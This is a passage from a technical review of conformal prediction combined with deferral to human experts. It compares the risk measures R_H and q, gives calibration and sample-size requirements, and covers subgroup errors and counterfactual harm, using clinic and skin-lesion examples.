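Babbar's experiments combine parts of both versions. They tune λ_D with the procedure for risk-controlling prediction sets, which needs a monotone risk such as q, but they use the estimator for R_H. Babbar also reports that the expert's error rate was lower than it would have been under random deferral. That comparison fits R_H, because under random deferral R_H equals the expert's overall error rate, while q equals the deferral rate regardless of the expert's accuracy.

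### From one rate to the other

Bayes' rule connects the two rates:

R_H = q · ε / d,

where ε is the doctor's error rate over all cases and d is the deferral rate, the share of cases that the system defers. Suppose that ε is 10% and that the user has limited q to 5%. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor would misdiagnose 100, and the system may defer at most 5 of these. How bad this is for the deferred patients depends on how many of them there are.

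| Deferral rate | Deferred patients per 1,000 | Most errors the limit on q allows | Highest possible R_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 20% | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

At a deferral rate of 20%, the limit on q gives deferred patients a strong guarantee. At 2%, it allows the doctor to be wrong about one deferred patient in four, although the doctor is wrong about only one patient in ten overall. This could happen if the deferral score mostly reflected how hard a photograph is for the classifier, and the 20 hardest photographs were also hard for the doctor. The turning point is where d equals q. If the system defers 5% of all patients and 5% of those the doctor would misdiagnose, it does no better than deferring patients at random.

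A system that defers nothing has q = 0, so it satisfies any limit on q. Its R_H is 0/0, which is undefined. In one of Babbar's tests, with simulated experts, the procedure deferred nothing when the human limit was well below the expert's error rate. Babbar calls this the trivial solution. The exact binomial test for R_H never certifies it, because the probability of zero errors in zero cases is 1, which makes the p-value 1.

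Medical data show a similar gap between two conditional rates. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that releases some lung-cancer patients without human review and sends the rest to a clinician. The system forms a prediction set for whether each patient will die within two years, and releases the patient if the set contains only survival. Of the 123 patients in the cohort, 28 died within that time. The researchers split the cohort at random 200 times and evaluated each rule on 61 patients per split. Under one rule, the system released an average of 39.0% of the patients who died, but only 14.8% of the released patients died.

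Here release corresponds to deferral, and death to an expert error. The rule released 57.5% of patients, so by Bayes' rule the death rate among released patients is 0.390 × 0.228 / 0.575, or about 15.5%. This is close to the reported 14.8%, which is an average of the rates from each split. A clinician who saw only the 14.8% would probably not guess that the rule had released almost two in five of the patients who died. The prediction sets' coverage was no sign of this either, at 91.0% against a target of 90%. Before Li and colleagues corrected the model's scores for the lower death rate in this cohort, the same method released nobody. For that case, they report 0% for the share of deaths released and leave the death rate among released patients blank.

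### The error of the whole system

Like Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the cost in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) counts only the error of whoever answers each case, so its expected value is the error rate of the whole system. Every wrong final answer belongs to either a deferred or a kept case, so

P(final answer wrong) = d · R_H + (1 − d) · R_K,

where R_K is the error rate of the final answers on kept cases. The total is thus an average of the two conditional risks, weighted by the share of cases to which each applies.

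If the prediction set were the final answer and counted as wrong only when it omitted the truth, R_K would equal R_M. A dual guarantee would then limit the total to d · α_H + (1 − d) · α_M, which can't exceed the larger of α_H and α_M. In the worked pair, the 6 expert errors and 48 misses would give an observed total of 54 in 1,000, or 5.4%.

By Bayes' rule, d · R_H equals q · ε. So if ε is 10% and q is at most 5%, the doctor's errors on deferred cases add at most 0.5 percentage points to the total error rate, whatever the deferral rate. This limit also holds for the system that defers 20 patients and gets 5 of them wrong, so the total error rate can be low even when the error rate in a small deferred group is high.

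In practice, the expert has to pick one label from the set, so R_K also includes wrong choices from sets that contain the true label. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) treats the size of the set as a trade-off, because a larger set omits the true label less often but makes the choice harder.

Suppose the doctor in the worked pair also chooses the final label for the 800 kept cases and must choose from each case's set. The doctor will get 48 cases wrong because their sets don't contain the true label. If the doctor also picks the wrong label in 10% of the other 752 cases, that adds about 75 errors. The final error rate is then 123/800, or 15.4%, on kept cases and 129/1,000, or 12.9%, overall, even though the observed R_H and R_M are both well below 10%. The human limit in Theorem 2 covers the doctor's 6 errors on deferred cases, but not the 75 wrong choices from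 sets that contained the true label.

The gap can also be large when the classifier picks the label. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-100, Babbar and colleagues used a simulated expert with 70% accuracy and deferred 20% of the images. With a model limit of 10%, the prediction sets for the remaining images contained between two and three labels on average, depending on the conformal method. The classifier's top label was wrong on 27.0% of those images, nearly three times the miscoverage limit. The system as a whole was wrong on 27.75% of all images, so the formula above gives

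R_H = (27.75% − 0.8 × 27.0%) / 0.2 ≈ 31%.

The expert's error rate on deferred images was therefore close to its overall rate of 30%, as expected if the simulated errors occurred at random. Deferral raised the system's accuracy from 65% to 72%, mainly because the classifier kept the images it could classify more accurately. This improvement does not show that the expert did especially well on the deferred images.

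### The bound to ask for

A hospital that wants to know how far it can rely on the doctor's answers to deferred cases should ask for a limit on R_H, together with a minimum deferral rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, all three of these conditions should hold:

R_M ≤ α_M, R_H ≤ α_H and d ≥ d_min.

The limit on R_H has a precedent in work on classifiers that abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lets the user set a target error rate and a failure probability. The method then selects which cases the classifier answers so that its error rate on those cases meets the target with high probability. R_H is also an error rate conditional on a subset of cases, but it measures the doctor's errors instead of the classifier's.

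Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, add a minimum rate at which the classifier must answer. They note that a system can meet a risk limit by answering very few cases yet be of little use. They write the conditional risk as E[AL]/E[A], where A is 1 when the classifier answers and 0 when it abstains, and L is its loss. The ratio is undefined when the classifier never answers, so they make no claim about the risk in that case. The same formula applies to the doctor if A marks the deferred cases and L measures the doctor's errors.

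The minimum deferral rate adds one hypothesis to the testing procedure for threshold pairs. The p-value for this hypothesis is the probability of deferring at least as many calibration cases as the pair did if the true deferral rate were exactly d_min. The pair's p-value is then the largest of three values instead of two, and the rest of the earlier argument stays the same. With 200 of 1,000 cases deferred and a minimum of 15%, the new value is about 0.00001, so the pair in the worked example still passes at its level of 0.002.

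A low minimum makes the risk harder to certify, because fewer cases count towards the estimate. In a simple Hoeffding bound on the ratio, the margin grows in proportion to 1/d_min. Yu and Liu reduce this to 1/√d_min by using the observed variance of the losses. Lowering the minimum from 20% to 5% would then double the margin instead of quadrupling it.

A limit on q is more useful for judging the deferral rule. If q is well below d, the rule is keeping cases the doctor tends to get wrong away from the doctor. But the user needs the doctor's answers on every calibration case to estimate q, and q becomes hard to check once the system is in use, because the doctor no longer reads the photographs that the classifier keeps. R_H is easier to monitor, since the hospital only has to follow up the deferred patients to learn their true diagnoses.

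A third option is to limit the joint probability P(case deferred and doctor wrong), which equals d · R_H, or 0.6% in the worked pair. It is always defined and, like q, is zero if the system defers nothing. It also gives the expected number of wrong answers on deferred cases per 1,000 patients, which helps a hospital plan for the cost of errors.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction for a classifier's errors in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They recommend the conditional rate at a fixed threshold, for instance to tell a patient how reliable an accepted prediction is. For comparing methods over all thresholds, they recommend the joint rate, because an average of conditional rates gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Replacing that average with one based on the joint rate substantially changed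 the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. A team could likewise compare deferral rules by the joint rate and then calibrate the chosen rule with a limit on R_H.

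## Conditions for both bounds to hold together

The procedure for testing threshold pairs guarantees both bounds only if the calibration cases, including the doctor's answers to them, resemble future cases. If those cases were used to choose the deferral rule, the tests must also account for that. Even when these conditions hold, the procedure may not certify any pair, because some limits on human risk are too strict for a given doctor to meet.

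### Photographs, diagnoses and answers from one source

The model's bound depends on pairs (X, Y) of a photograph and its true diagnosis. The human bound depends on triples (X, Y, M), where M is the doctor's answer, so a change in how the doctor works can invalidate the human bound without affecting the model's.

Suppose the doctor reads 200 deferred calibration photographs on a quiet afternoon and gets 4 of them wrong. For a single threshold pair and a human limit of 5%, the exact binomial p-value is about 0.03, so the pair passes at δ = 0.1. After deployment, the same doctor reads such photographs between appointments and gets 8% wrong. The patients have not changed, so the prediction sets keep their coverage, but the doctor's error rate is above the certified limit.

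The clinic therefore has to collect the calibration answers under the conditions of use, with the same time per case and the same access to the patient's history. A single round of answers can't reproduce the workload of every setting in the grid, because each value of λ_D sends the doctor a different number and mix of cases. A doctor who reads only difficult photographs all day may do worse than one who sees them among easy ones. After choosing a pair, the clinic could collect new answers under that pair's workload and test the pair again.

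If several doctors share the work, the bound covers the average over the group from which the clinic draws them, so it can fail for an individual doctor. Accuracy varied among the people who contributed to CIFAR-10H, a set of human answers to CIFAR-10 images. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reports that the 2,571 participants averaged 94.87% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.28 points.

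The binomial test also requires independent cases. If the 200 deferred photographs show only 20 patients, ten photographs each, a doctor who misjudges one patient may get all ten of that patient's photographs wrong, so the sample contains far less information than photographs of 200 patients would. Using one photograph per patient avoids this problem.

The clinic can allow for a change in conditions if it knows how large the change will be. For example, if it is confident that the error rate in use will be at most two percentage points above the rate in calibration, it can certify 3% in calibration and claim 5% in use. If it doesn't know the size of the change, it would need fresh calibration answers or a method that corrects the thresholds as outcomes arrive.

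### Why the order of deferral and calibration matters

A hypothetical classifier scores each photograph for two diagnoses, melanoma and benign mole. In 45 of 100 calibration photographs, it gives each diagnosis 0.5. In the other 55, it gives one diagnosis 0.9 and the other 0.1. The diagnosis with the higher score is correct in 50 of those 55, or 91%, so the classifier's confidence is about accurate. The true diagnosis therefore scores 0.1 in 5 cases, 0.5 in 45 and 0.9 in 50.

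With a model limit of 6%, ordinary calibration on all 100 cases sets λ_S to the sixth smallest of these scores, which is 0.5. Every undecided photograph gets a set with both diagnoses, and every confident one gets a set with a single diagnosis. The sets omit the correct diagnosis in 5 of the 100 cases.

Now suppose the clinic sends every patient with a two-diagnosis set to the doctor. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a general rule of this kind, in which the user chooses the largest acceptable set size and the system defers any case with a larger set. All 5 misses are among the 55 patients who stay with the classifier, so miscoverage in that group is 9.1%. The two-diagnosis sets, which could never miss, had kept the average below 6%. This example shows how deferring the largest sets forfeits the coverage guarantee, as Babbar and colleagues warn.

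*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes a medical version of the problem, in which a hospital asks for human review when a prediction set is too large and so treats small sets as reliable. It also cites an analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès that looked only at prediction sets containing the single label "active". More than 30% of these sets were wrong, although the nominal miscoverage was 1%.

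The clinic can avoid this by fixing the deferral rule in advance and removing the deferred cases before calibration, because the remaining cases are then still exchangeable with a new patient who isn't deferred. In the example, the clinic could defer whenever the classifier's top score is below 0.6. That leaves 55 calibration cases, and λ_S becomes the third smallest of their true-label scores, 0.1. Coverage is back above 94%, but only because each remaining patient's set now contains both diagnoses. If the clinic then deferred patients with large sets again, it would defer everyone.

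When the deferral rule depends on the calibration data, Jin and Ren restore exchangeability with what they call a reference set. For a new patient whom the rule has kept, their procedure swaps each calibration case in turn with that patient and reruns the selection. A calibration case enters the reference set only if the rule would have kept it in the new patient's place, and the procedure calibrates on this set alone. When the deferral rule depends only on the photograph, a swap cannot change which cases are deferred, so the reference set consists of the non-deferred calibration cases and the method is the same as that of Babbar and colleagues.

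When deferral depends on the size of a set that the clinic calibrated on the same cases, each swap can change the threshold and therefore the selection. The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the procedure must also try every candidate diagnosis. Jin and Ren show that the number of selection runs grows with the product of the numbers of labels, new patients and calibration cases. Seven diagnoses, 100 patients and 1,000 calibration cases would require about 700,000 runs, although Jin and Ren derive faster versions for common rules. Their theorem requires only that the selection ignore the order of the calibration cases. The coverage it guarantees is an average over calibration sets, so it does not provide the 1 − δ part of the dual guarantee.

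For that promise, the clinic can make the size rule part of the grid. Each setting specifies a threshold and a maximum set size, both fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. Within one setting, deferral again depends only on the photograph, and the binomial tests for R_M and R_H are valid. The clinic may choose among the settings only after the tests, as with threshold pairs. However, λ_S now affects who goes to the doctor as well as what the sets contain, so enlarging the sets no longer guarantees a lower R_M.

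*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also uses two thresholds, one for accepting a case and one for the size of its prediction set. It chooses the pair that gives the smallest average set while meeting a minimum acceptance rate and a risk limit. Nobody answers the rejected cases there, so it has no human bound. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains the selection rule together with the predictions, for numerical outcomes, and treats calibration on the accepted cases as an extension. Training them together may produce a better rule, but a bound still requires the calibration step.

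Other work controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected prediction sets that omit the truth. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) gives a single procedure that builds sets and selects the informative ones, such as those that are small enough, while limiting this rate. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) derives the best selection policy for known label probabilities, then calibrates it for estimated ones.

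An empty selection counts as zero in the false coverage rate, which matters when patients arrive one at a time. Jin and Ren note that for a single new patient the rate reduces to the joint probability that the system keeps the patient and the set misses, which ordinary calibration already limits. In the melanoma example this joint probability is 5%, within the 6% limit, but 9.1% of the kept patients have a wrong set. A clinic that wants to rely on the sets it keeps should ask for the conditional rate, R_M, for the same reason it should ask for R_H.

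### Whether deferral makes the sets smaller

Deferring the undecided photographs and recalibrating made the sets larger, which contradicts Theorem 1 of Babbar and colleagues. They conclude that the sets for non-deferred cases contain fewer wrong labels on average, assuming that a label with a higher predicted probability never has a lower conformity score and that the classifier's expected loss is lower on the non-deferred cases than on all cases.

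Both assumptions hold in the example. The conformity score is the predicted probability, and the average cross-entropy loss falls from 0.48 on all 100 cases to 0.31 on the 55 that remain after deferral. But the average number of wrong diagnoses per set rises from 0.5 before deferral to 1 after deferral and recalibration, when every set contains exactly one. Before deferral, only the two-diagnosis sets and the 5 misses contained a wrong diagnosis, one each.

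The proof uses a lower loss to derive a higher average score for the true label, then uses the higher average to derive a higher α_M quantile, which is the new threshold. The second step is invalid because the average can rise while the quantile falls. Deferring the middle group raises the average score from 0.68 to 0.83, but the 6% quantile falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the 5 lowest scores now make up 9% of the cases instead of 5%.

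| | All 100 cases | 55 cases after deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the true diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Set threshold λ_S for a 6% limit | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wrong diagnoses per set | 0.5 | 1 |

The proof similarly assumes, without justification, that a lower average score for the wrong labels means fewer of them exceed the threshold.

The failure can occur even when, as in this example, the classifier is well calibrated and the system follows the natural rule of sending undecided cases to the doctor. It occurs only when the model limit is lower than the classifier's error rate on the cases it keeps. With a limit of 10% and a large calibration set in the same proportions, the threshold on the kept cases would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and each kept patient would get a single diagnosis.

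One condition that does work is that the old sets already miss at most a share α_M of the kept cases. Recalibrating on those cases then doesn't lower the threshold, apart from the small finite-sample correction, so each kept patient's set is no larger than before. The clinic can check this by counting misses among the kept calibration cases.

Babbar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a toy problem designed to satisfy this condition. They defer the 15% of cases in which the true label has the lowest score. This removes exactly the cases that kept the threshold low, and the set for one test point shrinks from three labels to one. They acknowledge that this rule needs the true labels, which are not available for new cases. They also measured smaller sets in their image experiments, which is evidence about those classifiers and deferral rates but does not show that the theorem holds in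 general.

### Limits that a doctor cannot meet

The clinic can always meet the model's limit by lowering λ_S, if necessary until every set includes every diagnosis. No setting of λ_D is guaranteed to meet the human limit, because λ_D determines which cases the doctor answers and has no effect on how well the doctor answers them.

To see what deferral can achieve, let e(x) be the probability that the doctor is wrong about a photograph x. The doctor's error rate on deferred cases is the average of this function over the photographs that the rule selects:

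R_H(λ_D) = E[ e(X) | r(X) ≥ λ_D ].

R_H is an average of e(x) over the deferred cases, so it can't be lower than the lowest e(x). If the doctor errs on 10% of every kind of photograph, then e(x) = 0.10 everywhere and R_H is 10% for every deferral rule. A limit of 5% is then false no matter how much data is collected. A test may still certify it by luck, with a probability that the procedure keeps below δ. For instance, the probability that this doctor gets 45 deferred cases in a row right is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.9%.

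A doctor with the same overall error rate can meet the limit if errors are more common on some photographs than on others and the deferral score separates the two groups. Suppose the doctor errs on 2% of an easier group, which makes up 60% of the photographs, and on 22% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 22% = 10%. A system that defers only photographs from the easier group has an R_H of 2%. If it defers that whole group, it can also defer some of the harder photographs, and R_H stays within 5% up to a total deferral rate of about 71%. If the score does not separate the groups, R_H stays at 10%.

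The simulated expert in Babbar and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments resembles the doctor with a constant error rate. If its errors fall on images at random, as its accuracy on deferred images suggests, no deferral rule could bring the expert's error rate much below 30%. Experiments with such experts can show that deferral helps the classifier, but not whether a rule finds cases that suit the expert.

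Meeting both limits at once is harder when people and classifiers find the same cases easy. If the system gives the easy cases to the doctor, R_H is low, but the classifier is left with the difficult photographs and needs large sets to cover them. If the classifier gets the easy cases, its sets are small, but R_H may exceed α_H. Both bounds can hold with useful sets only if the doctor does well on some cases that the classifier finds hard, for instance because the doctor has information that isn't in the photograph.

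### How many cases the clinic needs

Even a good doctor can pass the test only with enough deferred calibration cases. If the doctor makes no errors in n_D such cases, the exact binomial p-value is (1 − α_H) to the power n_D. With α_H = 5% and δ = 0.1, the doctor needs at least 45 cases, since 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099 while 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.105. If the clinic tests 100 settings with the Bonferroni correction, the level falls to 0.001 and the minimum rises to 135.

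The next table gives the minimum number of deferred cases for a limit of 5% when the doctor makes a few errors. The last column gives the size of the whole calibration set, which is the number for 100 settings divided by a deferral rate of 20%.

| Expert errors | Deferred cases, one setting | Deferred cases, 100 settings | All calibration cases, 100 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 135 | 675 |
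| 1 | 77 | 181 | 905 |
| 2 | 105 | 220 | 1,100 |

These are the smallest samples that can pass, and a plan based on them will often fail. A doctor with a true error rate of 2% has a 40% chance of getting 45 cases in a row right and a 7% chance of getting 135 right. With 184 deferred cases and one setting, the test allows 5 errors, and the same doctor passes about 83% of the time. With 100 settings, reaching a similar pass rate takes about 600 deferred cases, or about 3,000 calibration cases if 20% are deferred. The test then allows 14 errors, and the same doctor passes about 77% of the time.

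The clinic also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it added a few cases at a time and tested after each addition until a pair passed, an unsafe pair would have many chances to pass, and the failure probability could rise well above δ.

Deferral also leaves fewer cases for calibrating the model's predictions. Babbar and colleagues calculate that a deferral rate of β multiplies the standard deviation of the coverage by 1/√(1 − β). To keep the same precision, the calibration set must be 1/(1 − β) times as large. At a deferral rate of 20%, the clinic would need 1,250 cases if 1,000 were enough without deferral.

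That figure covers only the prediction sets. Of the 1,250 cases, 250 would go to the doctor. With 100 settings and a 5% limit, the test would allow at most 2 errors among those 250, an observed rate of 0.8%. At low deferral rates, the human bound usually determines how much data the clinic needs. Deferred cases also cost more, because each needs the doctor's answer as well as a confirmed diagnosis.

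### Errors that gather in one group

Both bounds apply to averages over patients. Suppose the system defers 900 adults and 100 children, and the doctor misdiagnoses 18 of the adults (2%) and 32 of the children (32%). That is 50 errors in 1,000 deferred cases, so R_H is 5% and a limit of 5% holds, even though the doctor misdiagnoses almost a third of the children.

To rule this out, the clinic can add a separate hypothesis for children to every setting. As with the minimum deferral rate, this needs no further division of δ. But the test can use only deferred children. If children make up 10% of the deferred cases and the system defers 20% of all patients, getting the minimum of 45 deferred children with no errors takes about 2,250 calibration cases for a single setting. With 100 settings, the minimum rises to 135 children, or about 6,750 cases. The clinic could reduce the data it needs by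 oversampling children and testing the two groups separately, provided that it chose the children at random from all children.

Averages can hide just as much on the model's side. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested prediction sets on 15 two-class data sets in which one class was rarer. At a target of 90%, ordinary conformal sets contained the true label for an average of only 30.5% of rarer-class cases. With gradient-boosted models on a data set of truck component failures, where failures make up 1.7% of cases, the figure was 0.8%. The common class was so large that the sets could meet the overall target without covering the failures.

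They fixed this by calibrating a separate threshold for each class, which raised average coverage of the rarer class to 92.2%. The method works even though a new case's class is unknown, because it compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold. A clinic can likewise test the doctor's error rate on deferred melanomas alone, since the calibration data include the true diagnoses. Singh and colleagues caution that thresholds become unstable with fewer than about 50 calibration cases of a class.

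Any finite list of groups can miss one where errors are concentrated. For example, children with one skin condition may fare worse than children in general. Dividing the groups more finely leaves fewer cases to test in each, so the clinic has to decide in advance which groups matter most and gather enough cases for those.

### Methods that assume the doctor's error rate

Some recent methods use conformal sets to decide when to defer but take the expert's accuracy as given. Singh and colleagues let the system decide alone when a set contains exactly one label and send every other case to a human reviewer. A missed positive costs 10 units, a false alarm costs 1, and a review costs a chosen amount. With a review cost of 0.5, they report an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for the best fixed cut-off without review.

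Singh and colleagues' basic cost formula assumes a reviewer who is always right. In a second version, the reviewer has a constant error rate, and the savings persist as long as this rate is below 18%. This rate, R_H, applies only to the cases that reach review, which are the ones ambiguous to the classifier. A reviewer who errs on 10% of all cases might err on 25% of those. Singh and colleagues also concede that a heavy workload could tire reviewers and raise the rate. Their prediction sets with one threshold per class sent an average of 38.3% of cases to review, and the cost-adjusted version sent 71.9%.

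Checking the assumption would take little data. For a limit of 18% and δ = 0.1, a single setting can pass with as few as 12 deferred cases if the reviewer gets them all right. But the break-even point treats errors on positive and negative cases as equally frequent, and a missed positive counts ten times as much as a false positive. A separate test for positive cases would be safer.

Singh and colleagues propose raising the miscoverage limit when there are too few reviewers, so that the system defers less. This also changes which cases reach the reviewers, so a bound on R_H for the old limit doesn't apply to the new one. Since the dual guarantee covers all certified settings at once, a clinic could certify several in advance and switch between them as the queue grows. Switching is safe if the queue's length is unrelated to the difficulty of the next case and to how well the doctor works.

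Bary and colleagues' system accepts the classifier's answer when the prediction set has one label. If the set has more, the system picks the expert with the highest score on a measure they call segregativity. This is the expert's accuracy on past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer belong to the set. For a set containing melanoma and benign mole, it measures how well a doctor tells the two apart. The system needs no training, and a clinic can add a doctor by collecting a small sample of that doctor's answers.

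Segregativity makes the doctor's error rate look too low for three reasons. It leaves out past cases in which the doctor named a label outside the set. If a doctor saw 40 past melanomas and moles, got 24 right, confused the two in 4 and named some third condition in 12, the segregativity is 24/28, or 86%, while the accuracy is 60%. It also assumes, as Bary and colleagues note, that a doctor is equally good at all cases of a class, although the deferred melanomas are probably less typical than the ones in the sample. Finally, when the doctor is chosen for having the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate tends to be too high. If nine doctors were each right on 80% of such cases and the clinic had 40 answers from each, the best of the nine records would average about 89%.

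These biases matter little for ranking the doctors, and the system did well in tests. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, with nine simulated experts, it was right on 89.6% to 90.8% of images, depending on the classifier. The classifiers alone reached 81% to 84%, and the best single expert reached 80.6%. But the results include no bound on the experts' errors, and their error rate can't be calculated from the accuracy of the whole system. With one classifier, the system deferred 39% of the images to experts and was wrong on 10.4% of all images. The experts' error rate on the deferred images could therefore have been anywhere from zero, if they made none of those errors, to about 27%, if they made all of them.

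The clinic can add the dual guarantee to such a system without changing how the system works. Once the clinic has fixed the doctors' records, the system chooses a doctor from the photograph alone, so the clinic can treat the group as a single expert who gives the chosen doctor's answer. It then tests this expert's R_H on fresh cases, and for each case and setting it needs only the chosen doctor's answer. Bary and colleagues tried at least 99 miscoverage limits and kept the one with the highest accuracy. If the clinic tested 100 such settings against a human limit of 5%, each would need at least 135 deferred cases. At a deferral rate of 39%, that is about 350 calibration cases.

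## Bounds when the expert chooses from the model's set

A hospital may prefer that a doctor decides every case, with the model only narrowing the choice. The system then doesn't select cases to defer, and a wrong final answer on any patient counts as a human error. Most methods here require the doctor to choose from the prediction set. Under this strict rule, the final answer is wrong if the set omits the true diagnosis, or if the set includes it but the doctor picks a different one.

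### The ceiling that coverage puts on accuracy

Conformal calibration limits how often the set omits the true answer, but not how often the doctor chooses wrongly from a set that contains it, because calibration uses none of the doctor's answers. Even a doctor who always chooses the true answer when it is in the set will be wrong when it is not, so the doctor's accuracy cannot exceed the set's coverage.

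This ceiling can make a good doctor less accurate. With 99 calibration cases and a model limit of 10%, average coverage is 90%. A doctor who is right about 95% of patients when working alone would lose at least five percentage points of accuracy on average, however well they chose from the sets.

According to *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. The paper compares the rule to systems that restrict what pilots can do in normal flight. The ceiling does not apply to answers the expert gives with the system off.

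A clinic could bound the final error rate directly by showing the doctor the sets for its calibration cases, counting the wrong answers and applying the exact binomial test. But each value of λ_S produces different sets, so each needs its own round of answers. Testing twenty values on 1,000 photographs would take 20,000 answers, and a doctor who has already seen a photograph with one set cannot judge it afresh with another.

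### Predicting the doctor's choices

The method in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* avoids those rounds by predicting how the doctor would choose from each set. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the doctor, working alone, gives each answer for each true diagnosis. Let p(y′ | y) be the share of cases with true diagnosis y that the doctor labels y′. For a set C that contains y, the method assumes that

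P(doctor picks y | true diagnosis y, set C) = p(y | y) / Σ p(y′ | y),

where the sum runs over the diagnoses in C. This is a multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options. Removing an option shares out its probability among the others in proportion to what they already had.

Suppose a doctor who examines a melanoma without the model's help answers melanoma 60% of the time, benign mole 25%, psoriasis 10% and eczema 5%. If the model's set contains melanoma and benign mole, the doctor's predicted success rate is 0.60/0.85, or 71%. If it contains melanoma and psoriasis, the rate is 0.60/0.70, or 86%, because the doctor mistakes melanoma for psoriasis less often than for a mole. The rate is 100% if the set contains only melanoma and zero if it leaves melanoma out.

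The method then searches for the best balance between high coverage and short sets. With m calibration cases, λ_S can only equal one of m scores, so there are m thresholds to compare. For each threshold, the method builds the sets for a second sample of cases, the estimation set, and averages the predicted success. It picks the threshold with the highest average after subtracting a margin of error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is the same for every threshold, so it doesn't affect which one is picked.

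With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold's success rate is within two margins of the best available. The margin must bound estimation errors in both directions for all m thresholds at once, so it is √(ln(2m/δ)/2m) if the estimation set also has m cases. The printed formula omits the 2 inside the logarithm and therefore covers errors in one direction only. For m = 1,200 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 6.5 percentage points, so the guarantee allows the chosen threshold's success rate to be up to 13 points below the best. The researchers call the margin conservative, and in their simulations the search came very close to the best threshold.

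This guarantee accounts only for the random draw of the estimation cases. It concerns the success rate that the choice model predicts, so it applies to a real doctor only if the choice model and the confusion matrix are right. It does not use the coverage guarantee, so it would hold for sets built in any other way. The usual coverage guarantee requires a level chosen independently of the calibration set, and a search over 1,200 levels breaks that condition. A clinic that also wants to limit how often the sets miss the true label could test the chosen threshold's miscoverage on fresh cases.

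The choice model can fail because a confusion matrix averages over easy and hard photographs, while hard ones tend to get longer sets. Suppose half of the melanoma photographs are blurred. The doctor alone answers melanoma 90% of the time and mole 5% on the clear ones, and 30% and 45% on the blurred ones. The averages are the same 60% and 25% as before, so the choice model still predicts 71% for a set of melanoma and mole. But if the classifier produces that set mostly for blurred photographs, the doctor's success rate is closer to 0.30/0.75, or 40%. A variant of the method uses separate matrices for different levels of difficulty, which should reduce this error.

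*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) compared a choice model of this kind with the answers of people who had chosen from prediction sets. The model tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but its predictions followed the same trend across thresholds as their accuracy did. Such a model may therefore be good enough to rank thresholds but underestimate the doctor's errors too much to certify a limit on them.

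In simulations, the expert and classifier together are more accurate than either alone. With ten labels, an expert and a classifier who are each right half the time reach 68% together. On CIFAR-10H, the simulated expert alone is right on 94.7% of images and the three classifiers alone on 92.8% to 96.4%, while the expert paired with a classifier is right on 98.7% to 99.0%. No real expert used the system, and the same choice model was used to pick the threshold and to generate the expert answers for the evaluation.

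The researchers also simulated experts who break the model's main assumption. In the most severe version, a smaller set does not help the expert unless it contains only the true label. The expert still gained from the system on CIFAR-10H, because many sets contained only the true label. But every simulated expert did at least as well with a set containing the true label as with no set, so the tests leave out experts, such as doctors, whom a plausible wrong label in the set would mislead.

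### Harm to patients whom the doctor would have got right

A system can raise average accuracy and still make some answers worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) sets a limit on such cases. Its measure of counterfactual harm starts with a diagnosis that a doctor makes without the system. If the diagnosis is right, the harm is the probability that the same doctor would have been wrong with the system, everything else being equal. If it is wrong, the harm is zero, since the system could not have made it worse. An earlier definition starts with answers given with the system, so measuring harm that way would require a clinic to deploy the system and perhaps harm patients.

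Average harm, H, is the mean of this quantity over all patients. It compares two answers for each patient, but the clinic observes only one, so no amount of data identifies H without further assumptions. One part of H is easy to determine, because the strict rule forces a wrong answer whenever the doctor would be right without the set and the set omits the truth. The unknown part is how often a doctor who would be right without the set goes wrong when given a set that contains the truth.

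Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out. It assumes that if a doctor would pick the true diagnosis from a longer list, the same doctor would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. Working alone amounts to choosing from the list of all diagnoses, so a doctor who is right alone stays right whenever the set contains the truth. The formula for average harm is then

H = P(doctor right alone and truth not in C(X)),

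which a clinic can estimate from the doctor's solo answers and the model's sets.

The next table gives an example for 1,000 patients.

| | Truth in the set | Truth missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The sets omit the correct diagnosis for 80 patients, but the doctor would have misdiagnosed 30 of them without the system. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the system harms the other 50, so H is 5%.

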